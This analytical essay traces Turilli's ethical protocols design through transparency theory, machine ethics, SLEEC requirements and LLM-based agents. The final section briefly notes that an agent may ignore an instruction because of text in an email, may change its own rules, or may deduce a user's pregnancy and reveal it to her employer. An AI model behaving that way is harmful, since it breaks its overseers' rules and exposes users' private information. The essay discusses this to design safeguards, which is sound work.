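Less than two weeks after the seminar, in *The ethics of information transparency*, Turilli and Floridi (2009) asked what organisations should disclose. Computer scientists often call a process "transparent" when users do not notice it. Turilli and Floridi used the word in nearly the opposite sense, for information an organisation chooses to make accessible.

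They argued that transparency is not an ethical principle in itself. A computer that notifies its owner of a new email discloses information, but nothing of ethical importance depends on it. Transparency matters ethically only when it helps or hinders the practice of an ethical principle, and they called anything of this kind a "pro-ethical condition".

Some principles depend on information. The public cannot hold a company accountable without knowing what it did, and the recall of 13 million Firestone tyres in 2001 could protect drivers only if they heard about it. Other principles, such as privacy and copyright, regulate information by restricting who may see or use it. An organisation can support these principles by disclosing the restrictions, for example in a consent form that explains who will have access to a patient's data.

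Disclosure can also do harm if it is false, partial or excessive. Wider access to medical records might help researchers save lives, but might also expose patients to fraud. Turilli and Floridi therefore rejected both full disclosure and complete secrecy, and wanted organisations to weigh the consequences case by case.

This position is slightly inconsistent. They hold that information is true by definition, so a company that publishes false accounts discloses no information, yet they count such cases as transparency that does harm. It would be simpler to call false disclosure a failure of transparency.

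Their main practical proposal was that organisations should disclose how they produced their information as well as the information itself. A company's accounts depend on many decisions about which figures to collect and how to combine and interpret them. Someone who sees only the totals cannot tell whether the accountants made those decisions fairly. Similarly, customers of a service that hides their identity online need to know how it handles their data. Otherwise, they have no reason to believe that nobody can connect them to the websites they visit.

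Software now does much of this work, so an organisation that described only its employees' procedures would leave out a large part of the process. Turilli and Floridi wanted organisations to explain, for example, how their programs decide whom to authorise and whether they encrypt the data they send. Turilli's preconditions would make this possible because they connect each principle to the operations it restricts. An organisation could publish these "ethical designs" as evidence that it practises the principles it professes, which a code of conduct cannot show.

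The proposal still requires trust. Enron, whose misleading accounts Turilli and Floridi mention, could have published an equally misleading description of its accounting. An inspector can check a software specification against the code, but only if the organisation provides the code it really runs.

The paper also changed Turilli's method, although it presents the new version as the 2007 one. The designer now starts with descriptive, qualitative research, rather than a given principle, to find out which ethical requirements matter where the software will run, and only then applies the control closure. The case studies may well have prompted this change, though the paper does not mention them.

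The new first step is an improvement, because a designer cannot work out from a general principle what privacy requires in a pharmacy or a clinical trial. But it brings Turilli closer to Friedman and colleagues and exposes him to the same objection. A designer who interviews a medical team might learn that its members consider a study ethical if a committee has approved it, but would not learn whether they are right.

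### Later views of transparency

Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, quote Turilli and Floridi among the writers who connect transparency with intentional disclosure, and argue against relying too heavily on that connection. They point out that Edward Snowden's leaks made the US National Security Agency more transparent against its wishes. An organisation can also disclose a great deal that nobody understands. They define transparency as a state of affairs in which a particular audience can get and understand enough relevant information for a particular purpose. For moral transparency, that purpose is to explain how something supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals.

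The point about leaks does little to weaken Turilli and Floridi's argument, which concerns what organisations ought to disclose. A company has not met that duty if a whistleblower discloses the information instead. The point about understanding is more serious. Turilli and Floridi did require information to be comprehensible, but few of a bank's customers could make sense of a formal list of preconditions, though a regulator with technical staff might learn a lot from it. Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, comes to a similar view of European Union law, finding that transparency towards individuals is still relevant but that enforcement depends on what the authorities can find out.

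Machine learning makes the proposal harder to carry out. Hayes and colleagues note that some models are so complex that even experts may not understand them. A bank could still publish the conditions under which it runs such a model, including whether the customer must consent, but those conditions would not explain why the model rejected a particular loan application.

Policymakers have generally not adopted the idea that transparency is only a means. In *AI Transparency*, Sebastião and Dias (2025) compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, the EU and the OECD, and found that the documents promote transparency as an ethical principle but give too little concrete guidance on how to achieve it. On Turilli and Floridi's account, one reason may be that it is hard to specify what an organisation should disclose without first deciding which other principle the disclosure should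 serve.

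## Machine ethics and ethical requirements from 2011 to 2026

Turilli's article "Ethical protocols design" appeared again in 2011 in *Machine Ethics*, a collection on how to make machines behave ethically, edited by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. It is chapter 21, in the part of the book on approaches to the subject. The editors list it in their general introduction among the "artificial intelligence approaches".

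The article fits a little awkwardly there, because the editors wanted machines that make ethical decisions on their own. In Turilli's method, the designer makes the decision and builds it in, so the machine acts by itself but never considers what is right. When Miller and Taddeo (2017) reprinted the article in *The ethics of information technologies*, they put it in a part on well-being and technology design, directly after Friedman and colleagues on Value Sensitive Design.

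### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The philosopher James Moor, whose chapter opens the 2011 collection, offered a way to sort machines by their relation to ethics. Any computer with a purpose can do its job well or badly, but that alone has nothing to do with ethics. Beyond this, Moor distinguished four kinds of agent:

- **Ethical impact agents** affect people for better or worse. In Qatar, for example, robot jockeys replaced enslaved boys in camel races.
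- **Implicit ethical agents** behave acceptably because their designers constrained them. Programmers build cash machines so that they do not cheat the bank or its customers.
- **Explicit ethical agents** work out the best action themselves. They represent the situation and the possible actions and assess each by an ethical theory, much as a chess program assesses moves.
- **Full ethical agents** are human decision makers, who have (or at least seem to have) consciousness, intentions and free will.

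Turilli's consent phone is an implicit ethical agent. Its designer has already decided that the subject's refusal overrides the photographer's wishes, so the phone does not weigh one against the other. Moor thought everyone should accept this kind of machine ethics as desirable, and that good software engineering should include it.

Moor's categories do not match Turilli's. A learning thermostat is an agent in Turilli's sense because it can change the rules it follows, but it is not an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense because it has no ethical theory. This example shows a gap in Turilli's method, which is meant for agents as well as actors. If an agent can change its rules, the designer has to make sure it cannot change the ethical preconditions.

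In their 2004 article on artificial agents, a version of which is also in the Andersons' collection, Floridi and Sanders argued that an artificial agent can be morally accountable for the good or evil it does without being morally responsible. Blaming it would be pointless, but people can repair it, disconnect it or delete it. Turilli did not adopt this conclusion. He ended his own article by asking whether artificial actors or agents could have some form of morality or moral reasoning, but he left the question for later work, and his method does not depend on the answer.

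### Learning a principle from cases

Susan Anderson sees the ultimate goal of machine ethics as a machine that guides its own behaviour by an ethical principle and can justify what it does. The editors argued that built-in limits are enough for a cash machine, whose designers can foresee everything it might do, but not for a robot that looks after elderly people.

They described a demonstration video in which such a robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, tells her to show it the empty pillbox and lectures her on why the pills matter. Meanwhile, a relative watches over the internet, possibly without her knowledge. Turilli's method could handle the relative's monitoring, since a designer could make the video feed depend on the woman's consent. The lecture is harder to handle because whether the robot should nag her depends on how dangerous it is to miss a dose and how far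 she can decide for herself, and a yes-or-no condition is a poor way to balance the two.

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, objected that designers had mostly just prevented machines from doing unacceptable things, which often restricted the machines more than necessary. In their alternative, ethicists supply cases on which they agree, and a program called GenEth infers a principle that fits all of them.

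Their example is a car that can take control from its driver. They scored each option on five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. They then subtracted one option's scores from the other's. Two of their six cases involve speeding, and the table gives the scores for taking control minus those for leaving the driver alone. The other two duties make no difference in these cases.

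| Case | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger | −2 | +2 | −2 | Leave the driver alone |
| Driver is speeding with no apparent excuse | −2 | +4 | 0 | Take control |

From the six cases, GenEth derived a principle with five clauses, and an action is preferable if it satisfies any one of them. One clause is satisfied if the action scores at least 1 better on the speed limit and at most 1 worse on preventing harm. Taking control passes this test in the second case but fails it in the first, where it scores 2 worse on preventing harm, so the program has found an exception to the speed limit that nobody wrote as a rule.

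The principle also has a fault that does not show up in the six cases. Another clause ranks an action higher if it scores at least 1 better on staying in lane, whatever else it does. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take over and steer back. The lane clause ranks taking over higher, while the harm clause ranks leaving the driver alone higher, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that six cases could not cover everything an assisted-driving system might face, and expected further cases to refine the principle. Someone still has to think of those cases, as Turilli's designer has to think of the conditions.

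The car also needs facts to apply the principle to. In the hospital case, it infers the emergency from the destination in the driver's GPS, so a driver who wants to speed could enter a hospital's address. Turilli's consent variable could be wrong in the same way.

Anderson and Anderson limited their method to areas where ethicists agree, and held that machines should not make decisions elsewhere. Some contributors to the 2011 collection were uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all. According to the abstract of his 2023 article on PhilArchive, the philosopher Marcus Arvan used GenEth to illustrate a different objection, that existing approaches produce interpretations of ethical requirements that are either too strict, too flexible or too unpredictable.

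### Rules that nobody can break

The main objection to Turilli's method is that it is too strict, because people sometimes have a good reason to break a rule and a precondition allows no exceptions.

Turilli's own article contains a good example. Besides horror stories about camera phones, it mentions some welcome uses, including the arrest of men whom a witness had filmed roughing up another man in the street. With the consent phone, those men could have set their devices to "deny", and the witness would have had no footage. Most people would think the witness was right to film them without their consent.

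Turilli knew that software follows principles without exception, and he hoped that careful analysis of the principles would make this behaviour compatible with people's good will. He did not explain how to do the analysis or how to decide which principles to leave to people's judgement.

In *Digisprudence*, the legal scholar Laurence Diver (2022) examines the same rigidity in software generally. Like Anderson and Anderson, Diver uses the example of a driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital. Even a strict speed limit leaves room for this driver, because someone has to enforce it and may hear the excuse first. Diver gives three reasons why code lacks this flexibility: it runs whenever its conditions hold, regardless of the consequences; it does nothing when they do not quite hold, however close the case; and it can respond only to the features of the world that its designer thought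 to include.

The second and third reasons apply directly to preconditions. For example, a pharmacy robot might release a drug only if the name on the prescription matches a doctor on its list. If a doctor had just married and changed her name, a human pharmacist would telephone the surgery, but the robot would withhold the drug. The patient would go without it unless the designer had included a way for the robot to get help.

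Ugo Pagallo, a philosopher of law, had made a related argument about privacy. Pagallo (2011), in *Designing Data Protection Safeguards Ethically*, distinguished designs that encourage people to behave differently, designs that reduce harm, as airbags do, and designs that prevent harmful behaviour altogether. He accepted the first two for protecting personal data but rejected total prevention, for three reasons:

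- Privacy depends on context, and people choose different levels of access in different circumstances.
- Automatic enforcement replaces individual and collective choices, and can itself intrude on privacy. For example, the software that protects copyright on music and films can also monitor what people do with them.
- Legal concepts change with context and over time, so programmers cannot translate them into code with perfect accuracy.

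The first reason is weaker against the consent phone than against a fixed ban, because the subjects can change their policy whenever they like. The phone gives them a new choice by taking one away from the photographer, so the second reason still applies. The third applies to any method that translates principles into code, including Turilli's.

Rigidity also has advantages. Susan Anderson pointed out that people often act inconsistently when they are carried away by emotion, while a machine can follow a principle every time. Nobody would want the program that copies a bank's files overnight to make its own exceptions. How much harm a rigid rule does depends largely on what happens when it blocks something. If a research program cannot read a patient's file, it can usually wait for a person to look into the problem, but the witness to an assault has only a few seconds.

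Diver's answer is to require designers to build in choice, delay and human oversight, so that people can contest what the code does. Another answer is to write exceptions into the rules themselves. Diver notes that logicians have developed logics in which an exception can defeat a rule, but doubts that ordinary programming has widely adopted them.

### From values to SLEEC requirements

Requirements engineers have since taken up the problem Turilli posed. Aydemir and Dalpiaz (2018), in *A Roadmap for Ethics-Aware Software Engineering*, proposed that developers carry "ethics requirements" through every stage of a project, from asking people about their values to checking the finished product. They also observed that someone has to turn a demand such as "the system shall be gender neutral" into specific behaviour, which takes knowledge of both ethics and software. Like Turilli, they did not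 prescribe which values to adopt.

A more formal approach uses SLEEC requirements, rules that state social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms for autonomous systems in a form a computer can check. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) shows how to derive such rules from values. Its example is a network of body-worn sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies.

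They start with a value, such as the patient's autonomy, and choose something concrete to stand for it, in this case consent. The resulting goal is that the system must monitor only the vital signs the patient has authorised. They divide the goals into tasks, such as explaining the purpose of the monitoring and obtaining consent. For each task they record what triggers it, what must be true beforehand, how long it may take and what would prevent it. Software then converts the tasks into SLEEC rules.

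Mistakes can enter at any of these steps. The researchers also express the goal as a formula:

∀s ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ s ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(s)

Under this formula, if the patient has given full consent but has not authorised a particular sensor, the system does not monitor with that sensor. But the formula restricts nothing when consent is only partial, which is when the restriction matters most. Other rules may fill the gap, but this one does not achieve the goal the researchers state in English. Turilli's closure test failed in much the same way, because it captured only part of what the principle meant.

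#### Conflicts and exceptions

A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", and can include a deadline and exceptions that begin with "unless". Silva Junior and colleagues describe two of the sensor network's rules that can conflict. The first requires the system to notify a caregiver if a high-risk patient asks it to stop monitoring. The second forbids the notification if the patient asks for privacy and has not agreed to involve anyone else. If a high-risk patient makes both requests without having agreed to involve anyone else, the system has no permissible action.

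The LEGOS-SLEEC tool looks for such conflicts before anyone builds the system. It treats the rules as logical formulas and searches for a situation in which one rule applies but the others make it impossible to obey. If at least one exists, the conflict is "situational". If obeying the rule would break another in every situation, the conflict is "vacuous", and the rule is useless as written.

The designers could resolve the conflict over the caregiver by combining the two rules into one with an exception. In a slightly simplified notation, it might be:

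> **when** StopRequested **and** risk is high **then** NotifyCaregiver
> **unless** the patient has refused to involve others **then not** NotifyCaregiver

If a patient at high risk asks the system to stop, it must call the caregiver unless the patient has refused, in which case it must not call. If the risk is low, the rule requires nothing. The exception puts the patient's autonomy ahead of their safety, though the designers could equally have chosen the reverse. When the tool finds such a conflict, people have to decide which value should prevail.

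#### What the evaluation found

Silva Junior and colleagues tested their approach on this one system, in one negotiation session with two experts in requirements engineering and the engineer of the sensor network. The tool had found a conflict that arises when a patient changes to partial consent while the system is tracking them outdoors. One rule required the system to stop the tracking, and another required it to carry it out within 300 seconds of starting.

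The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The group agreed to anonymize the data and change how the system transmits them. They then removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of consent.

The researchers concluded that their approach can identify conflicts and support negotiation. It did both here, but one system and three people are too few to show how well it would work elsewhere. The outcome is also troubling because the group resolved the conflict by dropping the restriction that the patient's choice had triggered, and no patient took part. The researchers treat safety as non-negotiable but allow trade-offs over privacy and autonomy. Turilli's strong privacy requirement would have barred the system from extracting information from the patient's data without involving the patient. This might have made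 the product unworkable, but it would also have prevented three engineers from overriding the patient's choice.

SLEEC rules solve several difficulties in Turilli's method. They specify the value a variable must have, so a rule requiring consent cannot be confused with one requiring refusal. They can express duties to act as well as prohibitions, and they allow exceptions. The tool can also detect when rules would leave the system stuck, which Turilli's method cannot. But a rule can refer only to events and measurements that its designers have declared, so exceptions that nobody foresaw are still missing. The rules also do not determine whose values count or whether a recorded consent is genuine.

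### The citation record

The similarity between the two methods is not evidence that Turilli influenced the later one. Silva Junior and colleagues cite none of his work in their 30 references, although they cite a 2018 article by Floridi for the distinction between negotiable and non-negotiable ethics. Engineers could easily have thought of using a precondition without him, since preconditions were a standard part of software specification long before 2007.

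*From What to How*, a review of methods for putting AI ethics into practice that Floridi co-wrote, has a clearer connection to Turilli's work. Its reference list on PhilArchive includes both *Ethical protocols design* and the 2009 paper on transparency. The review sorts methods by the ethical principle they serve and the stage of development at which they can be used. Turilli's method would belong mainly to the design phase, when developers turn the purpose of a system into requirements. The same PhilArchive page lists 58 citations for the transparency paper and 11 for *Ethical protocols design*. These figures cover only works indexed on the site, but they suggest that philosophers have taken more interest in his account of transparency than in his method.

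Several of the reviewers later reported in *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) that almost all the existing tools were either too flexible or too strict. A tool that is too flexible lets a company claim to be ethical without changing much, while one that is too strict cannot respond to context. Turilli's method is at the strict end, so companies would find it hard to fake compliance if outsiders can inspect the code, but the method is open to the objections of Diver and Pagallo.

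### Agents built on language models

Turilli's method needs a list of the operations a system can perform, state variables that record the relevant facts, and a designer who writes the conditions. An AI agent built on a language model meets these requirements only in part. The model chooses the next action, and ordinary software carries it out, for example by sending an email or searching a database.

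An agent's operations are easiest to list when it has a few narrow tools. A hospital could give an agent one tool for booking appointments and another for reading a patient's file, and have the software check the patient's consent before opening the file. This is the kind of precondition Turilli proposed, and it holds whatever the model outputs. A tool that runs any program the model writes allows too many operations for a designer to list. The designer can still restrict which files and networks the program can reach, but this gives less precise control than a condition on each operation.

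Where the designer puts the rule also matters. An instruction to the model, such as "never open a file without consent", works more like a norm for a person than like a precondition. The model usually follows it but may misread it, or may disregard it because of text in an email. If the check is in separate software that the agent cannot modify, the agent cannot skip it. This also resolves a case Turilli left open, that of agents that can change their own rules.

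State variables are a problem when the relevant facts exist only in ordinary language. A patient might write, "My sister can know about the operation, but please don't worry her with the details," which no simple consent variable captures. A designer could have a language model read the message and set a variable, but the precondition would then be only as reliable as the model's interpretation of the message.

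The most serious limit concerns privacy. Turilli wanted to control the extraction of information, including what someone can deduce from data they are allowed to see. A language model makes such deductions as it reads, without calling a separate tool that software could block. An agent with permission to read a woman's calendar and shopping receipts might work out that she is pregnant and mention it in an email to her employer. Software can check whether the agent may read the calendar and write to the employer, but both checks would pass. Preventing the disclosure would require understanding what the email reveals, and Turilli reserved that kind of understanding for individuals.
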